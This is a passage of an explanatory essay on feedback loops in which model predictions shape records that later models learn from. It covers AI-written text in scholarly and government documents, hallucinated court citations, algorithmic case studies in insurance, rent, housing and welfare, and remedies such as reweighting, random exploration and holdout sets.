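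Whether the group finds the truth depends on how much the people and the system trust each other. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group fails to reach the truth if

number of people × system's trust in each person × each person's trust in the system > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

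New measurements keep arriving even when the group locks in, but they have less and less effect on what people believe. This happens because the evidence from measurements grows steadily, while double counting makes confidence grow exponentially. Hardt's condition fails for a similar reason when the share of fresh text shrinks too fast.

Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually falls as a group gets larger, so the formula does not mean that lock-in is certain with millions of users. A poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. Real people can also talk to each other and check the system's claims against another source, which the people in the model never do.

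To see what this might look like with opinions in words, Qiu and colleagues simulated a 100-member group, with every member played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The members started with opinions based on posts from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had access to all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions that had been spread out converged near one end of the scale.

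This is weak evidence about people. The instructions told members how much to trust the authority, and a language model may change its position more readily than a person would. The members also received no new evidence from the outside world.

### Changes in how people used ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the trunk and specific ideas on the outer branches. Two concepts that meet only near the trunk have little in common, so they counted users' messages as more diverse when more pairs of concepts met there. The main analysis covered the concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, about 2.5% of the total.

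If new versions had learned from users and were reinforcing users' ideas, diversity might start falling faster when a new version arrived. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, and the change was statistically significant on the main measure. Some other measures gave less clear results, especially for the last GPT-3.5 update.

Qiu and colleagues then examined the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors including language, time and how long each person had been using the site. More version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, and the difference lasted beyond the days around each switch. But only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

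Overall, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. They are also not certain why diversity dropped after new versions came out.

A new version might also change what people ask for because it is better at some tasks or answers in a different style, even if it had learned nothing from its users. News events or another change to the site around the same time could have a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training data, so they could not check whether each version had learned from the kind of conversations they studied. People may also ask a chatbot about a narrower range of subjects without narrowing their beliefs.

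The drops are therefore consistent with the loop but don't show that it exists. A chatbot company could test for it better by giving randomly chosen users an updated model, keeping the others on the old one, and comparing what both groups wrote over several months.

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) combined published personality-test results for 31 language models released between 2020 and 2025. Newer models gave more socially desirable answers, with an average rise of about 0.05 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadei and Internò suggest that models are becoming more agreeable because they learn from people's conversations with earlier models. But developers also deliberately train models to be polite and helpful, which could produce the same trend even if models didn't learn from those conversations.

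### How much official text comes from models

Both routes matter more if model-written text is common in the documents that people rely on and developers collect. Recent estimates of how common it is vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, counted words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from past trends. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these" and the rest used it at the expected rate, at least 25% of abstracts would have to be AI-assisted to explain the increase. Using many such words together gives a higher and more accurate estimate. By this method, 89% of open-access biomedical papers published that month and 68%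 of abstracts showed signs of AI assistance.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) concluded that AI tools had probably helped produce more than 10% of all papers published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the figure for biomedical papers that year was 52%. They think older methods systematically underestimated AI use because they looked only at how much more common certain words had become.

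To find AI-written text in parliamentary documents, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a detector on older texts and AI-written versions of them (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026). Atkinson and O'Bryan ran a commercial detector on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources (*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, 2026). The detector's maker partly funded their study. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting in court complaints from people suing without a lawyer (*The New Pro Se*, 2026).

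| Documents | What the figure measures | Before ChatGPT | Latest estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Papers with signs of AI assistance | Not applicable | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| UK parliamentary statements | Statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| UK parliamentary statements | Statements flagged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | Suvanto and colleagues |
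| Swedish parliamentary motions | Motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Swedish parliamentary motions | Motions flagged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Chinese government-related sources | Average share of text flagged | Near zero | 7% | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
| American government-related sources | Average share of text flagged | Near zero | 5% | Atkinson and O'Bryan |
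| US federal complaints without a lawyer | Complaints flagged, beyond the earlier rate | Not applicable | 13.9% | Cohen-Sasson |

The court figure covers only civil rights and "other statutory" cases, and only complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a form. The signal was statistically significant in four out of ten government sources. It was strongest at China's internet regulator, where the detector flagged 13% of the text, and absent from the American *Federal Register* documents about AI.

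Em dashes, which chatbots use often, are a cruder sign of AI use. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of congressional press releases containing one rose from about 13% to 24.8%. The rise is consistent with widespread AI use but doesn't show which releases a model helped to write.

These figures do not measure how much of the content came from a model. The 89% for biomedical papers includes papers whose authors used AI only to correct their English. Estimated use in 2025 was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are. In samples of equal length, AI assistance was about twice as common in the discussion of results as in the description of methods. That could matter for people's judgement, because authors use the discussion to say what their findings mean.

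For the same reason, we can't put 11% into Hardt's equation as the fresh share. A paper with AI-edited sentences can still report new measurements of the world, and an author may repeat what a chatbot told them in a paper that no AI edited. People may also have started using the marker words themselves, although Holzwarth and colleagues think this has had a smaller effect than direct AI editing.

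Suvanto and colleagues searched the parliamentary texts for acknowledgements of AI use and found none. A developer who wanted to exclude model-written text from these sources would therefore need a detector. Setting it to flag texts with a single suspicious paragraph would also remove some human-written texts. At that setting, it flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

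### False citations and a meaningless phrase

Some model-written text is false. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of these, 1,264 date from 2026. Many involve citations of legal authorities that do not exist. In one evaluation, even legal research tools that look up documents before answering hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

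The adversarial process gives courts some protection, because the other side has a reason to check citations. When a judge finds a false one, the ruling usually becomes part of the record too. A future model could then learn from the ruling that the case is fictitious, or it could learn the citation from the original filing without the correction. The tracker can't include false citations that nobody noticed, which are more likely to pass for real law. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged for AI drafting contained more citations than others, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others.

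The clearest documented case of later models repeating an error is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that has appeared in more than 20 published papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri described its history in *The Conversation* in 2025. It seems to have started with two papers from the 1950s, when digitisation joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian researchers, perhaps through a translation error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

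Snoswell and colleagues gave several language models passages from the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

In this case, an error passed from the scientific record into several generations of models, but no model invented it. It is also unclear how many of the later papers got the phrase from a chatbot. A model did invent the football match in the Birmingham police report, but no later model is known to have repeated it. Neither case therefore documents the whole cycle.

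## Real cases tested against the whole cycle

To find out whether a real case completes the whole cycle, we can ask five questions:

1. Did people or an institution adopt the model's output?
2. Did adoption change an outcome or a record?
3. Did the change leave anyone worse off than they would have been without the model?
4. Did a later model learn from the change?
5. Did people or models then treat the result as the baseline?

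All the answers have to concern the same change. If a company harms people with one model but trains the next on unrelated data, the cycle is incomplete.

A part of the cycle counts as documented if official records, a study or the institution's own account supports it. It counts as alleged if someone has made the claim but the institution disputes it or nobody has tested it. Otherwise it counts as unknown, though it may still have happened. Evidence for single links has already come from predictive policing and medical prognosis, so the cases here come from health insurance, housing and welfare.

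### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

After leaving hospital, many older Americans spend time in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people, an insurer decides how long to pay for this care. The company naviHealth helps insurers manage these stays. Its program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay, how much they will recover and where similar patients went afterwards. naviHealth began working on UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. In May 2020, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought naviHealth.

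In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep stays close to the predictions. The target was at first to stay within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). If a group of patients had 1,000 predicted days in total, a 1% target would allow 10 extra days, so one patient could stay more than 10 days longer than predicted only if others left early. Employees who did not keep to the predictions faced dismissal, according to STAT's summary of its findings, published by the Online News Association.

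UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. Only doctors can issue a denial, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for care.

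Even on this account, naviHealth adopted the output. An early review creates an early opportunity to stop paying but doesn't determine the result. STAT's reporting supports the claim that staff also delegated their judgement to the output, which UnitedHealth rejects.

It is harder to establish that the predictions shortened anyone's stay. Patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that, according to the lawsuit, plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 to continue their care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that it did not cover the care that one patient, Gene Lokken, received after a denial, but it denies the central allegations about nH Predict. Whether the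 program harmed Lokken depends on whether he would have kept his coverage without it, which the court has not decided.

### Denial rates that measure something else

UnitedHealthcare's denial rates, which people often cite as evidence about nH Predict, count the requests for admission that the insurer refused. They don't show whether nH Predict shortened the stays of patients who were admitted. In a 2024 staff report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the insurer had refused 8.7% of requests for care after leaving hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose ninefold.

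Other things changed during those years. UnitedHealthcare was considering other automated tools, and its early tests of one showed an increase in denials. The pandemic temporarily changed the rules for admission. UnitedHealth also says it has never used nH Predict for the other two kinds of facility in the 22.7% figure, which provide intensive rehabilitation and long-term hospital care.

More recent figures have a similar limitation. The US health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* in June 2026. The American Hospital Association summarises the report's findings on naviHealth, which handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.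 When patients or their doctors appealed, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refusals.

That is good evidence that naviHealth turned away people who qualified for care, and even those who won their appeals had to wait. It doesn't mean that 97% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. We also can't attribute the refusals to nH Predict, because the requests date from June 2024 and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admissions in May 2023.

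The most useful figures are not public. In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients in skilled nursing facilities had received notice that their coverage would end, and how long those patients had been there. They also asked how many had appealed successfully, and how soon the insurer had sent those patients another notice. Researchers could compare these figures with nH Predict's predictions to see whether coverage tended to end on the predicted day. They would still need a comparison group of similar patients whose care naviHealth managed without nH Predict.

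### Could shortened stays have trained the next model?

UnitedHealth says that the data behind nH Predict come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities. If naviHealth retrained the program on stays that it had helped to end, the case would meet the fourth part of the test.

In an invented example, half of a group of patients need 14 days of care and the other half need 26. A model that can't tell them apart predicts the average, 20 days, for everyone. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patients still in care go home, the records show stays of 14 and 20 days, which average 17. A model retrained on those records predicts 17 days, and the next one predicts 15.5. The cutoff shortens long stays but never lengthens short ones, so the predictions keep falling toward 14 days, even for patients who need 26.

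Real decisions are less rigid than this, and successful appeals would put some longer stays back into the data. What the data measured would also matter. If a family paid for six more days, those days would appear in a record of the whole stay but not in a record of the days the insurer covered.

Nobody has publicly established whether naviHealth retrained nH Predict on such stays, and the lawsuit may not settle it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design, purpose and use, and about how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. The surviving claims are that the company broke its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, which the plaintiffs can prove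 without knowing how the model was trained.

By September 2026 the court had not decided the central dispute or allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

If STAT's reporting is right, managers treated the predicted stay as the correct one, which comes close to a changed baseline. But that would be true even of the first prediction, before any retraining. The fifth part of the test is met only if staff took the shortened stays as evidence of how much care patients need, or if later models were trained on them as such evidence. It is not known whether either happened.

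### RealPage and the rent

RealPage sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes RealPage as the country's largest supplier of such software for ordinary apartment buildings. In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that landlords used RealPage's software for at least 10% of American rental homes.

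Landlords have adopted RealPage's recommendations, but how often is disputed. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords do not have to follow them. Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90%, whereas RealPage has said they adopted fewer than half. Neither figure measures how much the software changes decisions. Like a judge who agrees with a risk score, a landlord who accepts a recommendation might have made the same decision without it. A landlord might also reject a recommendation but still use it as a starting point.

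In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment. The Council of Economic Advisers put the increase at about $70. Both estimates depend on an economic model of what landlords would have charged if they had set rents independently, which nobody can observe.

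Calder-Wang and Kim also found some support for the industry's defence. Buildings that used the software raised rents more in good times but cut them more in bad ones, as expected if the software helped landlords respond to demand. RealPage says it helps them make "informed, independent decisions", in a statement carried by National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The higher rents and the harm to tenants are therefore allegations supported by some evidence. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025 without a trial, so its case ended without a ruling on them.

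### Two loops in the rental software

The settlement distinguishes between how the software recommends rents and how RealPage trains the models behind it. Rents could feed back into recommendations at either stage.

The first loop doesn't require retraining the model. According to the Justice Department, two of RealPage's products recommended rents using confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers. The department alleged that the products also used competitors' data to set a price floor and ceiling, and that recommendations could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. If several landlords raised their rents, the same model could then recommend a higher rent to their competitors. The settlement bans most use of competitors' confidential data when the software recommends rents, and requires the software to treat increases and decreases alike.

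The second loop runs through training. RealPage's AI Revenue Management product relies on three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew. The settlement limits the confidential data that RealPage can use to train them:

- The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
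- RealPage can't use rents, except in the model that predicts how tenants will respond to a renewal offer.
- The existing models can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on confidential data can't distinguish between areas within the country at all.

These rules are meant to protect competition and would not necessarily stop a feedback loop. A lease from last year can still reflect last year's recommendations. Leaving out most rents doesn't fully solve this either, because the rent affects whether tenants apply or renew.

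Suppose shared software has pushed up rents across a city. Tenants who face an 8% increase renew anyway, because every other apartment has gone up too. A model trained on these renewals could learn that tenants will accept 8%, and the software might then recommend similar increases. But if many tenants left instead, the model would learn that large increases lead to empty apartments. If the training data were older, the model would still learn either pattern, but later.

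Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims* reports that RealPage can still train its models on data pooled from all its customers, as long as the data are old enough. The company says it was already using older data. The models are therefore documented to learn from leases signed by landlords who use the software, but it is unknown whether the software's effect on those leases has changed later recommendations.

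A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. It is unknown whether tenants or landlords have come to see any additional rent as normal, though the lawsuits show that at least some people have not.

### Zillow's estimates and the housing market

The property website Zillow publishes an estimated value, called a Zestimate, for most homes in the United States. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives house-price algorithms as an example of a possible feedback loop. Zillow is a good place to look for such a loop because outsiders can see both the estimates and many of the sale prices.

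In *Human-Algorithm Interactions: Evidence from Zillow.com*, a working paper first published in 2022, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied updates to Zillow's algorithm, which change a home's estimated value even though nothing about the home has changed. They found that both asking prices and sale prices responded to the estimate, and that Zillow then quickly revised its estimates for that home and similar ones. The adopters were buyers and sellers, not an institution, but the first, second and fourth parts of the test are documented. The new prices affected later estimates, whether or not Zillow had refitted the model.

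In simulations by Fu, Jin and Liu, however, disturbances faded because each step passed on only part of the change before it. They also found that the disruption that followed the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 faded within a few months.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. All the other evidence puts a house's value at $300,000, but Zillow estimates it at $340,000. If the buyer and seller give the estimate 30% of the weight when they agree on a price, the house sells for $312,000. If Zillow then uses that price as its estimate for an identical house next door, that house sells for $303,600, and a third, priced the same way, sells for about $301,100. The feedback strength, β, is 0.3. It was higher for the invented lender, but more importantly, the lender's rates caused additional defaults. Here, buyers and sellers only weigh the estimate against other evidence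 of the same value. As long as that evidence is sound and independent of the estimate, the price returns to $300,000.

An estimate can still look more accurate than it is. The first one was wrong by $40,000, but it missed the sale price by only $28,000 because it had moved that price closer to the estimate. In a 2020 paper on machine learning and house prices, Nikhil Malik warned that an algorithm could underestimate its errors in this way, and that sellers might then rely on it too heavily.

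Even a temporary error harms people who trade while it lasts. The first buyer in the example paid $12,000 too much, while later buyers paid nearly the right price. The seller's gain doesn't cancel the first buyer's loss. Fu, Jin and Liu's main findings are about prices, though, so how much particular people lost is unknown.

Zillow lost money buying homes to resell based on its own forecasts. In November 2021, it announced that it would close its home-buying business after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter. A company that loses money from its own errors has a strong reason to notice them, whereas an insurer that wrongly ends someone's care may save money.

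Zillow is therefore a partial counterexample. It shows a feedback loop between predictions and outcomes, but the evidence suggests that the errors did not become a lasting baseline.

### Welfare-fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Welfare offices have less independent evidence than house buyers do, because they usually find fraud only in the cases they investigate.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. People with high scores could face an investigation. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, and the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. The reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking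 poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

Training a model on past investigations can bias it without creating a feedback loop. A loop would have required the city to investigate people because of their scores and then train a new model on the results.

The first half of that loop is documented. The scores helped decide whom the city investigated, and so which recipients' files contained a finding. It is unclear whether a later version learned from those findings. There is good evidence that the scores treated groups unequally, but we don't know how many people were investigated who otherwise would not have been. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit, the city's public spending watchdog, warned that the system could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city suspended the system that year.

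Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, covers its history. Smart Check used only 15 pieces of information and left out details such as nationality and gender. But it was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, and in early tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants.

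The developers corrected this bias by giving some cases more weight in training than others. When the city tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the system now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also failed to show that Smart Check was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

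Reweighting can change how much each past investigation counts, but it can't show what investigators would have found in cases they never opened. Amsterdam discovered the problem because it tested the model on new applicants and compared results between groups. It also stopped the pilot before the results could be used to train a replacement that the city would rely on, so the later parts of the cycle had little chance to happen.

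### Where the evidence runs out

None of the cases documents all five parts:

| Case | Adopted | Changed an outcome or record | Caused harm | Later models learned from it | Became the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documented, but strict use is alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| RealPage | Documented, but its extent is disputed | Alleged, with supporting estimates | Alleged, with supporting estimates | Training on customers' leases documented, effect unknown | Unknown |
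| Zillow | Documented | Documented | Unknown | Documented for later estimates | Evidence against |
| Rotterdam | Documented | Documented | Unequal scores documented, harm to individuals alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amsterdam | Documented, in a pilot | Documented, in a pilot | Wrong flags documented, effects on people unknown | City stopped first | City stopped first |

Adoption is the easiest part of the cycle to document, because companies advertise their products and staff can describe how they use them. Harm is harder to document, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model. The largest gaps in the evidence are in the last two parts.

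Much of the gap in the evidence on retraining is due to secrecy, since outsiders can seldom observe it. The RealPage settlement lets the Justice Department inspect the software's code and ask for documents on how the company trains it. A monitor will also check compliance for at least three years. But the settlement doesn't give tenants or independent researchers the same access.

Courts may also have no reason to ask about retraining. A patient can win a contract case by showing that a program replaced a doctor's decision, and the government can bring an antitrust case by showing that competitors shared data. Neither has to trace the effect into a later model. Even a company that wanted to trace it would need to have kept its old models, the dates it replaced them, and a record of which decisions each one influenced.

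The fifth part requires evidence about people as well as software. Researchers would have to ask nurses how long patients need care, or tenants what counts as a fair rent, before the model was introduced and again several years later. Such studies would be most useful in places where nobody is complaining. Cases usually reach a court, an auditor or a newspaper because somebody noticed a harm and objected, so searching well-known scandals will tend to miss harms that people have come to accept.

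## Breaking the cycle in data and training

Breaking any one link stops the cycle, so an institution can act without proof of the whole cycle. It can change which records it trains on, how it decides some cases, or which outcome it trains the model to predict. But stopping the cycle does not always stop the harm, since the invented lender's high rates would still make some borrowers default.

### Reweighting what patrols find

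In the urn model of policing, the area with slightly more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues found a remedy that changes only which crimes enter the data. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and records the crime only if that ball's colour differs from the first's.

Suppose that a share p of the balls stands for area A. The officer goes to A with probability p, has a 10% chance of finding a crime there, and then draws a ball for B with probability 1 − p. In B the chance of finding a crime is 11%. On any given day, then:

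chance of a new record from A = p × 10% × (1 − p)

chance of a new record from B = (1 − p) × 11% × p

Both lines contain p × (1 − p), so that factor cancels when we compare them. New records from A and B arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, regardless of where the officer has been going. In the long run, A gets 47.6% of the patrols and B gets 52.4%, instead of 0% and 100%.

| A's share of visits | A's share of new records without the remedy | A's share with the remedy | Share of discovered crimes that police keep |
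|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 47.6% | 19% |
| 60% | 57.7% | 47.6% | 48% |
| 20% | 18.5% | 47.6% | 31% |

The remedy acts at retraining, so patrols still affect what officers see but no longer distort the next model. The drawback is that it discards data. When A gets 90% of the visits, the police leave about four-fifths of the crimes they discover out of the training data.

They could instead keep every record and divide its weight by the area's share of visits. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952. But if one of two areas gets 1% of the visits, each crime found there counts as much as 99 in the other, so a few chance finds could change the estimate a lot.

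Ensign and colleagues apply the filter only to crimes that officers discover, because residents' reports don't depend on patrols. They also tested it on PredPol's algorithm, using the two Oakland regions from their earlier simulation. The algorithm's allocations varied wildly between runs without the filter, but with it they fluctuated noisily around the correct share of 56.7%. A police force could use the filter without access to the software's code, because it changes only the input data.

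The filter corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for how easily they find crime when they do. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but drug use happens outdoors in one and indoors in the other, so a visit to the first is twice as likely to find an offence. The filter would send two-thirds of the patrols to the first area. It also can't help an area that officers never visit, because there are no records to reweight.

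### Approving some cases at random

A lender that rejects a whole group has the same problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. The model accepts only one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, so its new training data contains only their repayments. Raising one type's score lowers the other's, so retraining gives the accepted type the highest possible score, and the model keeps rejecting the other 90%. With complete data, it would have given both types the same score.

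The lender can fill the gap by approving some applicants whom the model would reject. This practice, called exploration, keeps the lender's decisions from distorting the record. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's dilemma over whether to use clients to improve its risk estimates or treat them according to its current estimates.

The invented lender shut out one group after five of the group's first 20 borrowers defaulted. That put the group's estimated risk at 25%, above the lender's 20% cutoff, although the true risk was 10%. If 2,000 members of the group apply the following year and the lender approves 5% of them at random, about 10 of those 100 borrowers will default. The lender will then have seen about 15 defaults in 120 loans, or 12.5%, which is below the cutoff, so it will start lending to the group again. If the true risk had been 30%, about 30 of the 100 would have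 defaulted, and the lender would have lost money confirming that the group's risk was above its cutoff.

Some lenders approve some applicants without using their credit scores. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a trial by a digital lender in Nigeria that included 46,937 new applicants. The lender approved half of them automatically, whatever their credit score, and the other half only if their score was high enough. The first loans had limits between about $2.75 and $35.75. The German company Kreditech also gave some customers loans without scoring them. These loans account for about 2,000 of the nearly 60,000 applications in the data that *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses.

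Making some decisions at random may have a low financial cost. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random reduced the collector's performance score by about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The borrowers were simulated, so the result doesn't show how random decisions affect people in debt.

The main ethical objection to exploration is that random decisions can harm people. An applicant who would normally be rejected but gets a loan by chance may be unable to repay it, and probably doesn't know that the lender is running an experiment. A welfare office that opens files at random will put some honest people through an investigation. But an institution that never explores may exclude a group indefinitely because of an error it can't detect. Random inspection also spreads the burden over everyone, instead of placing it on the people an untested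 model flags.

A lender can reduce the risk by keeping its experimental loans small, and by approving some people at random but never rejecting anyone at random. This is harder for an employer, which would have to hire some of the applicants its model rejected, because an interview wouldn't show how well they do the job.

Valdrighi and colleagues proposed a method in which the lender sets upper and lower limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. This requires no random approvals. They proved that retraining then stays within a fixed distance of the stable point it would have reached with complete data. In their lending simulation, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

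The guarantee depends on the limits. If the lender knows nothing about the people it rejects, the only limits it can justify are 0% and 100%, and the guarantee is weak. If it sets narrower limits and they are wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. The method is also designed to reach a stable point, which can itself be harmful.

### Holding some people out

An institution can protect retraining for everyone by giving up use of the model on a small group of cases, called a holdout. The old model can't influence the outcomes of these cases, so its effects don't carry over to a new model trained on their records.

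In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), James Liley and other statisticians briefly suggested fitting each updated model to cases the old model had not influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues worked out the details for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). Shortly before each update, a hospital stops giving doctors the scores for a random group of patients, and the doctors treat those patients as they would without the score. The hospital fits the new score to data from this group and uses it for everyone else.

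Restricting training to patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough. Doctors may have left a high-scoring patient untreated because they could see that the patient was healthier than the score suggested. A model trained on such patients would underestimate the risk to others with the same score.

A holdout can also lead to better treatment than ordinary retraining. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. In their example, doctors treat more heavily when the score is higher. Retraining on treated patients might settle on a score of about 30%, so doctors would treat the patient only mildly and the risk would stay there. A score fitted to a holdout would stay at 50% and prompt stronger treatment.

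### How large a holdout must be

If the holdout is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. Suppose that k₂(n) equals c + a/n, where c is the cost with unlimited training data and a/n is the extra cost of having only n patients. The total is then lowest when

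n = √(a × N ÷ (k₁ − c))

The best holdout size therefore grows with the square root of the population. A hospital system with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large, so each patient is half as likely to be in it.

Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population of 5 million, with an update every five years, the score would cover about 400,000 pregnancies. One estimation method gave a best holdout of 10,271 women, or 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same either way, at 8,172 and 8,164. When the best size is uncertain, the larger holdout is usually safer, because the expected number of cases can rise quickly if the holdout is too small. These figures rest partly on synthetic data, because the researchers did not have the records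 behind the original score.

Women in the holdout would be somewhat more likely to develop pre-eclampsia, because their doctors would be worse at judging who needed aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks ethically doubtful. They argue that the alternatives are worse, because the score becomes inaccurate for everybody if the hospital never updates it or updates it on treated patients. In their model, the total cost of either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population, while the cost of a well-chosen holdout grows more slowly.

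The argument for a holdout assumes that some loss to the patients who go without a score is acceptable. It fails if leaving even one patient without a score would be intolerable, and it is strongest for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often good enough. Doctors can also spoil a holdout by learning which signs the score is based on and looking for them in patients who don't have one. A hospital could prevent this by assigning held-out patients to doctors who don't treat scored patients.

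The argument also assumes that the score helps people. At the invented lender, borrowers in the holdout would be better off and would have little reason to object to the experiment. If the lender charged 1,000 members of the second group the ordinary rate, about 40 would default, compared with 200 at the model's recommended rate. The lender might object to the lost interest.

### Scotland's hospital admission score

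Scotland has faced this problem on a national scale. Its SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland introduced version 3 in 2012–13 and recalculates the scores every month for most of the population. GPs can see their patients' scores and may offer extra care to those at high risk.

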